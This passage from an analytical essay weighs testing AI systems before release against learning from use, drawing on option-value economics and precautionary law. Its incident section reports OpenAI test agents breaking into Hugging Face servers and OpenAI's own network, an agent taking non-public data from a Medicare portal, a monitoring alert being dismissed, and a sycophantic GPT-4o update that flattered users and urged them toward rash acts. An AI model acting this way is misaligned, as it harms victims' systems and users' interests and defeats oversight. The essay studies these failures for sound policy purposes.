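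Some ethical theories reject the objection more completely. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) reviews eleven theories and finds that reversibility matters a great deal to utilitarians, who judge acts by their consequences. For deontologists, who judge acts by duties, a wrong act remains wrong even if someone undoes the harm. A developer who takes this view could not justify a dangerous release by setting aside money to compensate victims.

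*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) presents a formal model that divides the harm from an AI agent's actions into reversible and irreversible parts. In the model, neither review, which detects harmful actions, nor the ability to undo harm can replace prevention when the harm is irreversible. Much of this result follows from defining irreversible harm as harm that nobody can undo. The result does not establish how much of a real loss is irreversible, which is what people who stress compensation dispute.

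### The objection that irreversibility without severity does not matter

Sunstein accepts much of this second objection. Losing a wisdom tooth or a very small forest with no wildlife is irreversible, but neither needs a special principle to protect it. On this view, irreversibility is an "amplifier" that makes a serious harm worse, but a permanent change must be bad and reasonably large to justify much precaution.

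The formula for ranking harms already allows for this objection by including the damage *L*. Sunstein notes that pollution that kills 200 people is more serious than pollution that only makes them ill, and that irreversibility here is part of the seriousness. A tester who rates a harm as more severe because it is permanent, and then raises its priority again for being irreversible, therefore counts its permanence twice. Estimating *L* strictly as the damage if nobody responds avoids this.

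The objection is weaker when nobody yet knows how severe a loss will be. Suppose a hospital throws away 5,000 old tissue samples to save $8,000 a year in storage. The loss seems trivial until, ten years later, a new disease appears and doctors want to know when it began to spread. The samples might have helped them find out, but the hospital can't replace them. Irreversibility matters here because people can't undo the decision when they learn that they misjudged the severity of the loss, which is the concern behind the first of Sunstein's two conceptions.

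### A ranking of eleven kinds of harm

Khan and Prithula also rank harms by reversibility. Their taxonomy sorts 66 types of harm into eleven categories. From least to most reversible, these are environmental harm, damage to physical infrastructure, bodily harm, psychological harm, damage to reputation or identity, social and political harm, digital harm, legal harm, damage to personal relationships, corporate losses and personal financial losses.

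The two ends of the list are plausible. Extinction is about as permanent as a harm can be, and insurance or a new job can often repair a financial loss. But Khan and Prithula give no data or method for the ranks. The numerical scale and statistical tests they use elsewhere show how strongly the eleven ethical theories support treating each category as a harm, not whether people can reverse it.

Some of the order is hard to defend. Infrastructure ranks above bodily harm partly because a collapsing bridge or dam may kill people, but those deaths are bodily harm. The ranking table also seems to have an editing error. In eight of the eleven rows, the explanatory note describes a different category. For example, the note for psychological harm is about company bailouts, and the one for bodily harm is about rebuilding infrastructure. The notes are in order of category code instead of rank. The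 column for how long each harm lasts seems to have the same error.

Even in a corrected table, the categories would be too broad. Bodily harm includes both a death, with an *s* of 0, and a sprained wrist, with an *s* close to 1. The dismantled court would rank sixth, as a social and political harm, whether or not the government that closed it was still in power. A tester could use the list as a reminder of harms that are easy to overlook, but would still have to estimate how reversible each one is.

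## How fast a harm arrives and how long a response takes

How much harm people can prevent depends on both how fast it develops and how fast they respond. Suppose a faulty pricing agent could bankrupt a retailer in six hours, but an automatic limit stops it after one minute, so the retailer loses very little. Now suppose an AI design tool makes a small error in a footbridge that will cause the steel to fail after five years, but engineers inspect the bridge only every ten. Nobody stops this second harm, even though it develops thousands of times more slowly than the first.

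Harm onset is the time from the triggering act or release to the point where people feel serious damage. The response window is the time after a harm starts during which a response can still prevent most of the damage. A fast harm has a short onset, but whether a developer can wait and see depends on the response window.

### Five stages of a response

Suppose a heating company uses an AI system to control its customers' boilers, and an update makes them run too hot. Most of the pipes would burst after about 40 days. The company's response has five stages:

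- Detection takes 12 days, until the helpdesk notices that complaints about fuel bills have doubled.
- Attribution takes 6 days, because the engineers suspect the boiler manufacturer before they find the fault in the update.
- The decision takes 2 days, because the update also fixed another fault and some managers want to keep it.
- Action takes 1 day, while the engineers prepare the old version and send it out.
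- Effect takes 3 days, until the last boilers have connected to the internet and installed it.

The total is 24 days, so the company saves most of the pipes. In general, a developer can leave a harm to post-deployment learning only if

detection + attribution + decision + action + effect < response window.

The damage done in the meantime must also be tolerable. If the boilers waste $50,000 of fuel a day for 24 days, customers lose $1.2 million, which the company can refund. But if the boilers also leak carbon monoxide and kill three customers in that time, the company should have tested for the fault beforehand, even though it still saves the pipes.

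The stages can overlap, so adding up their lengths gives a cautious estimate of the total response time. For example, the company could have told customers to turn down their boilers on day 12, before anyone knew the cause.

How long the window lasts depends on when the damage occurs. If a harm costs $1 million a day for 100 days, the window is 50 days, and a response that takes 25 days prevents $75 million of the loss. If $80 million of the same $100 million loss occurs on the first day and the rest is spread evenly over the other 99, the window is less than a day, and a 25-day response prevents only about $15 million. A harm that keeps doubling has a shorter window than its slow start suggests.

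These times affect *r*, the share of the damage that people can prevent or remedy. Three incidents involving OpenAI's models give some idea of how long the stages take in practice.

### The GPT-4o update, April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says the model endorsed harmful statements.

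Staff watched early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they saw that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night they changed its standing instructions, which quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about another 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults. The full withdrawal came about five days after the first release.

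Attribution was probably easy, because OpenAI had only just changed the model. The company restored the old version before it knew exactly why the update had gone wrong. Its early assessment, on 2 May, was that several changes had each looked useful but might have caused the problem in combination. Attribution therefore only has to identify what to switch off.

### The attack on Hugging Face, July 2026

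OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates its agents' break-in at Hugging Face to 11 and 12 July. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, Hugging Face's own reconstruction begins on 9 July and ends on the afternoon of 13 July, after its security team had cut off network access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

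Hugging Face disclosed the attack to the public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company had found no evidence of tampering with the models it hosts for the public. The company knew that an AI agent system had carried out the attack, but not which model the system used or whose model it was. It didn't need this information to close its own systems, so it acted before it had identified the source of the attack.

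After the attack on Hugging Face was stopped, the agents broke into more of OpenAI's internal network from 13 to 19 July. Axios reports that they could read 956 stored secrets there. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to start shutting down the tests, and the next day the staff linked the agents to the Hugging Face attack. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), they made the link when they asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that it already had. Hugging Face had published its disclosure four days earlier.

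OpenAI (2026) announced its role on 21 July and later said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model most responsible. It could do this because the model had never left the company.

A response could have begun before the attack. Axios reports that in late May a team inside OpenAI saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity, but those on call decided that the test did not have to stop. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. The monitoring tool worked on 27 June and the delay came from the decision to let the test continue, so better monitoring would not have helped much that day.

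### The Medicare portal, June to September 2026

While researching medical spending, another OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data and parts of internal files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the breach to the early morning of 19 June in Australia (still 18 June in the United States).

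OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and staff read it the following afternoon. They confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September. The prime minister's office didn't hear about the breach until nine days after the email.

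Detection therefore took 54 days, and OpenAI waited another 30 before telling the agency. Attribution took hardly any time, because OpenAI found the breach in its own records. OpenAI knew about the weakness, but only the Australian government could repair it. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it waited because it wanted to finish investigating and give a detailed account. OpenAI now says it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

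Detection might easily have taken longer. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI found the breach only because the attack on Hugging Face had prompted it to review its models' earlier activity. The Australian government's systems had missed the breach, and *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that investigators would look into why.

Even so, the damage was small because the portal held aggregated statistics. The defence minister said it contained no patient's medical history, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records. The response came far too late to limit the damage. If the portal had held the medical histories of Australia's 27 million people, the agent could have copied some on the first day, and even a response within hours might have been too slow to protect their privacy.

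| | GPT-4o update | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm began | 24 April 2025 | 11 July 2026 | 18 June 2026 |
| OpenAI noticed a problem | 27 April | 19 July | 11 August |
| OpenAI knew its own system was the cause | 27 April | 20 July | 11 August |
| Days from start to known cause | 3 | 9 | 54 |
| Main repair | Old version back by about 29 April | Hugging Face cut access on 13 July | Work under way by 14 September |

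The two incidents in 2026 happened during training and testing, so OpenAI had not chosen to wait until release to learn about these harms. Their timings are still relevant because OpenAI controlled the agents and had records of what they had done, and a developer may have neither advantage after a release.

Response times varied by weeks across the three incidents, but three incidents at one company can't show how long a typical response takes. A plan that allowed three days, the time it took to recognize the GPT-4o problem, would have fallen about seven weeks short for the Medicare breach. A developer deciding what to leave until after release should compare the window with the time a slow response takes, not an average one.

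### Shortening the response and lengthening the window

A harm that fails the condition today may meet it later if people respond faster. OpenAI's head of strategy told an Australian parliamentary committee that the company now monitors its models in real time during tests, with an alarm that sounds if they use the internet unexpectedly. According to Infobae, he said this allowed OpenAI to tell the state of New South Wales about another case of improper access within 48 hours. After the attack spread through its systems over a weekend, Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week.

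AI can speed up the investigation too. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and says this took hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models it tried first refused to process real attack commands, so it switched to a model running on its own computers. It now advises other companies to have such a model ready before an attack.

Laws can shorten the delay between discovering a harm and telling the people who can repair it. Reporting such a breach had been voluntary, as OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the government plans to make reporting compulsory through a law it will introduce in 2027, but Infobae notes that the announcement set no deadline for reports. In the Medicare case, a duty to report would have shortened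 the delay by up to 30 days, but it would not have reduced the 54 days that passed before OpenAI knew of the breach.

The other approach is to delay the harm so that there is more time to respond. Suppose an AI-assisted attack stops the pumps at a town's waterworks. The engineers need 20 hours to restart them, but the tanks hold only 8 hours of water. If the town builds tanks that hold 30 hours of water, the engineers can restart the pumps before anyone runs out.

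The policy researcher Helen Toner describes a related idea, the "adaptation buffer", in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). Once a leading developer has built a model with a dangerous capability, others will eventually be able to reproduce it much more cheaply. The buffer is the time before the capability becomes widely available, and its length depends on how far open models lag behind the best closed ones. Toner argues that governments and companies should use this time to prepare, because keeping the capability from everyone else indefinitely is unrealistic.

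*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) makes a broader case for adaptation, which it defines as reducing the harm to expect from a given capability once it has spread to a given extent. A measure can avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. For the waterworks, a law against such attacks might deter the attacker. Larger tanks would be a defence, lengthening the window for a response, and emergency deliveries of water would be a remedy, reducing the damage if the response comes too late.

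OpenAI has given Hugging Face and other defenders access to its cyber-capable models so that they can find weaknesses before attackers do. It expects that models from other developers, including open-source ones, will soon be about as capable as those in the July attack. Defenders may therefore not have long to prepare.

Adaptation still depends on testing before release, because people can use a buffer only if they know it has begun. A test that finds a dangerous capability in a leading model gives the waterworks a reason to start building its tanks. The buffer can also be too short. If the capability spreads in nine months and the tanks take two years to build, the town is exposed for fifteen months. For some harms, there may be no good defence to build.

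### Which harms developers can leave until after release

The inequality is hard to apply directly because nobody knows in advance exactly how long each stage will take. A developer can instead check four simpler conditions, all of which the tax chatbot met: someone is watching for the harm, they can identify its cause, the provider can withdraw the system, and the early victims are few or the provider can compensate them.

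People monitoring an AI system have to look for the right thing. Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, it tried the update on a small number of users and collected their ratings, and they seemed to like it. A sycophantic model is likely to get good ratings from the people it flatters, so ratings alone were a poor way to detect sycophancy. OpenAI later wrote that the trial lacked the right signals to show the problem in enough detail.

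Harms are hardest to trace to a model when the victims never interact with it. A bank may notice that more of its customers are falling for fraudulent emails but be unable to tell whether an AI model wrote them, or which one. Even Hugging Face, which had thousands of recorded actions to study, couldn't identify the model. If a fault in a model makes fraud easier, the developer may never hear about the victims, however carefully it monitors complaints. Harms that build up gradually from many causes also take longer to detect because they are hard to trace.

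A provider can easily withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, as GPT-4o did, but not one whose parameters other people have already downloaded. Even a hosted model can be hard to withdraw safely if people depend on it. Suppose a city's ambulance service has used an AI dispatcher for three years and no longer has enough staff to dispatch crews by hand. If the dispatcher starts sending some ambulances to the wrong address, switching it off may delay all of them. The provider could switch it off on the first day of the fault, but couldn't do so safely until the city had hired and trained more staff.

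The GPT-4o update met the first three conditions reasonably well, but much less clearly met the fourth. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. OpenAI does not say how many of them the update harmed, but if one user in 100,000 made a damaging decision because of the model's encouragement, that would be 5,000 people. Some might have sent an angry email and later apologized, while others might have left a job or stopped a treatment. Restoring the old model would not reverse those decisions. A fault that is easy for the developer to correct can therefore still do irreversible harm to a user, so the developer has to estimate *r* from the user's losses.

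### The objection that somebody still suffers first

When a provider relies on learning from deployment, somebody has to be harmed before the provider corrects the problem. The correction helps later users, but the people harmed first usually did not agree to take that risk for them. Someone who lost a job after following a chatbot's advice may reasonably ask why the developer used her to find the fault.

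Testing time is limited, so leaving a smaller fault until later is defensible if it protects others from a much worse harm. The people exposed to the smaller fault haven't agreed to their risk, but neither have the people who might die in an epidemic. This argument applies only when testers have to choose between tests. It doesn't excuse a developer that could easily have run the test or already knew of the problem.

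The GPT-4o update is a doubtful case for that reason. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some of its expert testers said the new model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because the automated tests and user trials looked good, and it now calls this the wrong decision. Waiting a few days to follow up the testers' doubts would have taken little time away from testing for more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI has since said it is adding sycophancy tests to its release process.

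No set of tests will find everything, however. OpenAI argues that real use helps it notice subtle problems, such as changes in tone. This seems right, since the company had not fully recognized how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Unless developers stop releasing models, some users will always be the first to encounter a fault, but developers can reduce the number of these users and their losses. If the GPT-4o update had gone to 1 per cent of users, the same hypothetical rate of harm would have affected 50 people instead of 5,000, though the company might have needed longer to notice. A developer could also set aside money for compensation before a release, while the terms don't yet depend on who is claiming it.

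OpenAI also plans an optional trial for users who want to give feedback on a model before its general release. This partly answers the complaint about consent, since volunteers know they are testing something unfinished. But people who turn to a chatbot during a personal crisis are unlikely to have signed up, so a fault that mainly harms them could go unnoticed until the model reaches everyone.

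## The option-value argument for testing before an irreversible step

If people learn about a system's harms only through use, somebody has to suffer the first one, but testing before release delays everyone's access to the system. Economists studied a similar choice in the 1970s, when governments were deciding whether to dam rivers and clear wilderness. They found that an irreversible act has an extra disadvantage when useful information is on its way. A calculation that uses only average outcomes leaves out this disadvantage.

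### Why waiting can be valuable

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether a government should develop a natural area now or preserve it for the time being. The government doesn't know how much people will value the area in future, but it will know more later. If it preserves the area, it can still develop the land if people turn out not to care, but it can't undo development if they turn out to care a great deal. Only waiting lets the government use the new information, so waiting is worth more than a comparison of average benefits suggests. The French economist Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year and called it the "irreversibility effect".

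The argument applies only when the outcome is uncertain, the step is irreversible and a government can learn more before taking it. The OECD includes all three conditions in its account of how cost–benefit analysis should treat such decisions. Without the chance to learn, a government that waits a year faces the same choice with no better information. The argument doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, so it applies even to a government that cares only about the average result.

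### A worked example

A developer might have a model that would bring benefits of $10 million in each of two periods. There is a 10 per cent chance that the model is dangerous, in which case releasing it in either period would cause an irreversible loss of $200 million. Releasing it now is worth $20 million − 0.1 × $200 million = $0 on average, the same as never releasing it.

A test would cost 2 and take the whole first period, so the developer would give up that period's benefits, but it would show for certain whether the model is dangerous. There is a 90 per cent chance that the model is safe and the developer earns 10 in the second period, and a 10 per cent chance that the developer shelves it. Testing first is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7.

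If the developer had waited without testing, a release in the second period would have been worth 10 − 20 = −10 on average. It would have decided against the release and earned nothing. The information raises the value of waiting from 0 to 9 before the cost of the test, and economists call this gain the quasi-option value. In general, if *B* is the net benefit of a release in the second period and E stands for an average over the possibilities,

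quasi-option value = E[max(*B*, 0)] − max(E[*B*], 0).

The first term is what the developer gets by choosing after it learns whether the model is safe, and the second is what it gets by choosing beforehand. In the example, *B* is 10 for a safe model and −190 for a dangerous one, so the first term is 9 and the second is 0. The difference cannot be negative, because a developer can always ignore what it has learned.

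Ignoring this value can lead to the wrong decision. If the loss were 180 instead of 200, releasing now would be worth 2 on average, so a developer that compared only "release" with "don't release" would release, even though testing first would still be worth 7.

The formula for ranking harms in the first section counted only the damage that a test prevents. Here the test prevents an average loss of 20, but it also costs 2, delays benefits worth 10 and leads the developer to give up an average of 1 in second-period benefits from a dangerous model. Subtracting these three amounts from 20 leaves the same 7.

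These costs can outweigh the quasi-option value. With a 1 per cent chance of danger, releasing now is worth 18 and testing first is worth 7.9. Testing first is better only if the chance of danger is above about 6.3 per cent, so a harm's irreversibility doesn't by itself justify holding back a model to test for it. A faster test is easier to justify. If it took a tenth of the first period, testing first would be better whenever the chance of danger was above about 1.7 per cent.

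### When people can stop the harm, and when the test can fail

The calculation so far assumes that releasing a dangerous model causes the full loss of 200. If instead the first period of use reveals the danger, and the developer can then limit the loss to 20, releasing now becomes the better choice. The developer earns 10 in the first period and has a 90 per cent chance of earning another 10 in the second. The average loss is 0.1 × 20 = 2. Releasing now is therefore worth 10 + 9 − 2 = 17, compared with 7 for testing first.

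The comparison depends on how much damage the harm does before it stops. If this loss is *x*, releasing now is worth 19 − 0.1*x*, so testing first, which is worth 7, is at least as good when *x* is 120 or more. A slow harm might do 20 by the end of the first period, while a fast one might do 150. Speed can therefore justify testing first even though the developer can eventually stop the harm. If *r* is the share of the damage that people can prevent or make good, releasing now is better in this example only if *r* is above 40 per cent.

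The test may also miss a dangerous model. Let *d* be the probability that it catches one, and assume that it never condemns a safe one. If the developer releases every model that passes, testing first is worth

9 − 19 × (1 − *d*) − 2 = 19*d* − 12.

The 19 is the average net loss from releasing every dangerous model in the second period (0.1 × 190). When *d* is below 12/19 (about 63 per cent), testing and then trusting the result is worse than not releasing the model. At 50 per cent, for example, testing and trusting the result is worth −2.5.

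If the test catches fewer than about 53 per cent of dangerous models, the developer shouldn't release the model even after a pass. At 53 per cent, a pass lowers the chance of danger only from 10 to 5 per cent, which gives an average loss of 10, equal to the second period's benefits. Failing safe models does less damage here. A test that catches every dangerous model but wrongly fails a third of the safe ones is still worth 4.

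### Option value and quasi-option value

The term "option value" has an older meaning. The economist Burton Weisbrod introduced it in 1964 for the amount people would pay to keep something available in case they want it later. For example, a family might have a 30 per cent chance of visiting a mountain park next summer, and a visit would be worth $100 to them. Their average benefit is $30, but they might pay $35 to guarantee that the park stays open. The extra $5 is an option value in Weisbrod's sense. Later economists traced it to people's dislike of risk, which makes it similar to an insurance premium.

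Quasi-option value comes from learning, so the developer in the example would pay up to 9 for the test result even if it were indifferent to risk. The family, by contrast, would pay its $5 even if it expected to learn nothing before the summer. Investment economists also use "option value" for the benefit of delaying a purchase that a firm can't reverse, and Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, discusses how that idea relates to the environmental one.

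*Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) showed that quasi-option value also differs from the value of information in the decision as a whole. The two are equal in the original example, but not if the loss is 150. Releasing now is then worth 5, so a free test would raise the value of the best available plan from 5 to 9, a gain of 4. The quasi-option value is still 9, because it measures how much the test adds to the value of waiting. A developer deciding what to pay for a test should therefore use 4.

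### Waiting can be irreversible too

The benefits that people miss during a test may be lost permanently. If a hospital could use the model to recognize blood poisoning earlier, some patients who could have been saved will die during the test. The numerical example already treats the first period's benefits as lost, but it may undervalue them. If counting these deaths added 8 to the loss from delay, testing first would be worth −1 and releasing now would be better.

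Spending on precautions can also be irreversible. The OECD notes that people often can't convert specialized equipment, such as fishing fleets, to other uses. The economists Charles Kolstad and Robert Pindyck studied this problem in climate policy. Emissions are hard to remove from the atmosphere, which favours acting early. But a power company that scraps its coal plants can't recover the money if warming proves milder than it feared, which favours waiting. Either effect may be larger.

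Before calling testing the cautious choice, an AI developer therefore has to compare what people would permanently lose from a release with what they would permanently lose from a delay. A few weeks' delay to a consumer chatbot usually does little lasting damage, but a year's delay to a medical system might do a great deal.

### Learning does not always favour caution

Arrow, Fisher and Henry's result supports taking fewer irreversible steps today if one expects to learn more, provided the choice is all-or-nothing or benefits rise in proportion to the amount of development. Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that with other kinds of benefits, the prospect of better information can favor either more or fewer irreversible steps early on.

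The prospect of learning more later can justify a larger irreversible step now. For example, a village has an aquifer that never refills. It holds either 60 or 100 units of water, with equal probability, and the villagers must make it last two years. If they will never find out which, they have to plan for 60 and use 30 a year. When a geologist promises to measure it at the end of the first year, they can expect more water on average in the second year, so they can use more in the first. If their benefit rises with the logarithm of the amount they use each year, their best choice for the first year is about 35, even though they can't put the extra 5 units back.

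How often this happens is partly an empirical question about people's preferences. Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich later found that the direction depends on attitudes to risk. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognized, but fails when people strongly prefer to spread their consumption evenly over time.

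Publishing a model's parameters is close to an all-or-nothing decision, so Arrow and Fisher's result applies fairly directly. A developer that can choose how many people have access is more like the village. Hanemann also warns in the 1989 paper that some of its conclusions need changing when there are many possible levels of development instead of two.

Another assumption matters more for AI. Hanemann (1985) pointed out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives with time, whether or not anybody develops the land. If the only way to learn about a system is to use it, a developer that waits will learn nothing. Two economic models of AI adoption differ on whether learning about a system requires using it.

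### Acemoglu and Lensman's case for gradual adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have disastrous uses. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage, and some of these sectors can't switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster will come, but each year without one makes people more confident that none will.

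In this model, a planner should switch a sector to the new technology once

gain in output this year > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × loss from being stuck with it.

Here *μ* is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, *λ* is the yearly rate at which the disaster would then strike, and *η* is the probability that the sector can't switch back. If *η* were zero, the planner would switch as soon as the new technology produced more than the old one, so all the delay in the model comes from irreversibility.

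In one example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20 per cent chance that the technology is disastrous and an average wait of 20 years before the disaster. Half the sectors can't switch back, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability that the technology is disastrous falls to about 8 per cent. If the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, the economy should take about 40 years to adopt it fully. If it grows 1.8 points faster, full adoption should take almost 60 years.

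Surprisingly, a better technology should spread more slowly, because the damage grows with the technology's capabilities, which makes being stuck with it worse. But adoption should start earlier. On the same assumptions, the safest sectors meet the condition above and switch after about 9 years, compared with about 18 for the slower technology. Only the dangerous sectors should wait longer, because faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner where the damage is smaller than the benefits.

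The 60-year figure is fragile. It assumes that the technology grows by 3.8 per cent a year for ever while people discount the future at 4 per cent, so damage in the distant future counts almost as much as damage today. Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution in interpreting their conclusions, and note that faster adoption may be best if regulation can prevent misuse. Their stronger result is that the right delay is longer in sectors where the potential damage is greater.

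Private firms get this wrong because they count only part of the damage they might do to others. Acemoglu and Lensman propose taxing each sector by the expected damage that its firms ignore, so the tax is higher where reversal is less likely. If a government can't set separate taxes, it can still help by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen, while letting firms in other sectors decide whether to adopt it. Testing for fast and irreversible harms first applies similar reasoning to risks.

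### Gans's case for learning from use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the risk at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does. They think this is reasonable because people can gradually recognize many misuses without widespread adoption. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this kind of learning "lab learning" and examines the alternative, in which people discover a harm only by using the system and so discover it sooner when more people use it.

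His model has two periods. If the technology is harmful and, say, 30 per cent of possible users adopt it in the first period, a regulator has a 30 per cent chance of discovering the harm before the second. If benefits are 10 per period at full adoption, and there is a 35 per cent chance that the technology causes a harm of 30 per period, a regulator with no chance to learn whether it is harmful would reject it, because the expected net benefit per period is 10 − 0.35 × 30 = −0.5.

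If adoption is reversible, the regulator should accept that small loss and let everyone use the technology. Full use reveals the truth, so there is a 65 per cent chance of earning 10 in the second period and the regulator ends the use otherwise. The total is −0.5 + 6.5 = 6. Ignoring discounting, full adoption is worthwhile on these figures as long as the chance of harm is below 50 per cent. (The formula for this limit in Gans's January 2024 draft has a minus sign where his own payoffs require a plus, and would put it at 100 per cent.)

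If adoption is irreversible, anyone who adopts in the first period must continue in the second, even if the technology proves harmful. Full adoption is now worth −1. The regulator's best choice, worth about 1, is to let about 46 per cent of users adopt the technology rather than to ban it. Partial adoption gives a reasonable chance of discovering the harm and leaves more than half of the potential users free to avoid it.

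Gans compares each case with that of a regulator who will learn nothing. He calls a regulator optimistic if, before any learning, the expected benefits exceed the expected harm, and pessimistic otherwise.

| How people learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| From use | Adopt faster | Optimist adopts more slowly; pessimist may adopt faster |
| In the laboratory or with time | No change | Optimist adopts more slowly; pessimist makes no change |

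Gans agrees that irreversibility can be a reason for delay. He disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman about where information about harms comes from, which probably differs between harms. He says laboratory tests work well for physical products such as drugs, but can miss effects that appear only when people change their behaviour. A social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial and still change how millions of people behave. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* summarizes his view that misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers are hard to assess without real deployment.

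Acemoglu and Lensman use education as an example of irreversibility, because schools that have adopted chatbots may be unable to remove them even after it becomes clear that they harm learning. Gans uses it as an example of something a laboratory can't assess. If both are right, neither waiting nor full release is satisfactory, and the sensible course is a trial in a limited number of schools. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) recommends a similar policy of running more small-scale experiments instead of pausing AI development.

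A small trial is much less reassuring for some other harms. In Gans's model, the damage is proportional to the number of users, so adoption by 1 per cent of people causes 1 per cent of the harm. But one user with a contagious pathogen could cause an epidemic, which wouldn't be much smaller if the other 99 per cent had no access to the technology. Gans says that his paper is mainly about harms with recent precedents, such as job losses and misinformation. Testers can also check whether a model can help with a pathogen without anyone releasing one. That makes it more realistic to assume that people can learn about such a harm before the model is used, but somebody has to run the test, because nobody will learn what the model can do just by waiting.

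Gans thinks testing could be the cheapest way to learn, and he suggests that governments try to make it more accurate.

### Combining tests with limited use

Real developers can learn both by waiting and by using a system. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine both kinds of learning in one model. In their model, a firm decides in each period how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back down. The firm is more eager to scale up than society is, either because it ignores some of the harm or because it would get a disproportionate share of the gains. It may also know more than the regulator about the risk.

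They show that the regulator can use an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how far the firm can scale up in each period. The regulator bases the cap on how fast it would expand the technology itself, and adjusts it as it learns more. The limit gives the best guaranteed result whatever the firm knows, because a firm that chooses to go more slowly also helps society. If a firm with private information is more eager to expand than the public but still holds back, it has probably found a reason that the public would share.

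In the model, people can also reduce the danger while they wait, for example through safety research or vaccines, which gives a regulator a second reason to slow down. But Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the regulator can enforce the cap and see how far the firm has gone. Harm in their model also depends on the current scale of the technology, so the model, like Gans's, fits a single catastrophic use poorly.

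Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a scheme closer to the worked example. A regulator first decides whether to allow immediate release or require a restricted trial in a "sandbox". It then uses the results to decide whether to approve the system for the public or withdraw it. They find that this achieves the best result for society, whereas a tax on harm doesn't, partly because developers disagree about the risks and a regulator can't observe what they really expect. If the harm would be catastrophic, the sandbox would also have to prevent the model from causing it during the trial.

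### Whether review can replace prevention

The option-value argument compares ways of learning before an irreversible step. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) makes the claim, mentioned earlier, that review can't replace prevention when the harm is irreversible. That claim is about AI agents already in use, and prevention here means making an action impossible, for instance by never giving an agent permission to make payments that can't be reversed.

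The proof compares an institution's limit on extreme losses with the smallest loss it could achieve through review and repair alone. In the example, a catastrophic action has about a 0.6 per cent chance of occurring in each session and costs at least $50,000. The institution wants its average loss in the worst 1 per cent of sessions to stay below $2,500. But catastrophes make up at least 59 per cent of those sessions, so the average is at least about $30,000, however much the institution spends on review.

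The last step depends on Nagaraj and Lee's assumption that review can't stop a catastrophic action before it happens. They acknowledge that if review blocks such actions with probability *q*, the minimum loss shrinks to 1 − *q* of its original size and review can replace some of the prevention. In their simulation, the average loss in the worst 1 per cent of sessions is about $148,000, so review would have to block about 98 per cent of catastrophic actions to meet the limit by itself. These figures are all illustrative. A bank that holds every large transfer until two employees approve it might meet this demanding standard, but *q* is zero for a bank that reads its agents' records the next morning.

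The claim has therefore been shown only for review that comes too late. Nagaraj and Lee accept that an institution has to establish, for each system, whether its review comes in time.

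## The environmental-law standard of serious or irreversible damage

The developer in the worked example knew that its model had a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, but real developers rarely know the probability. Environmental law has a rule for such cases, the precautionary principle, which allows governments to act against a threat before scientists are sure it is real.

### Principle 15, element by element

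Principle 15 of the United Nations' 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* calls on governments to apply the precautionary approach widely, according to their capabilities. Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, they may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation.

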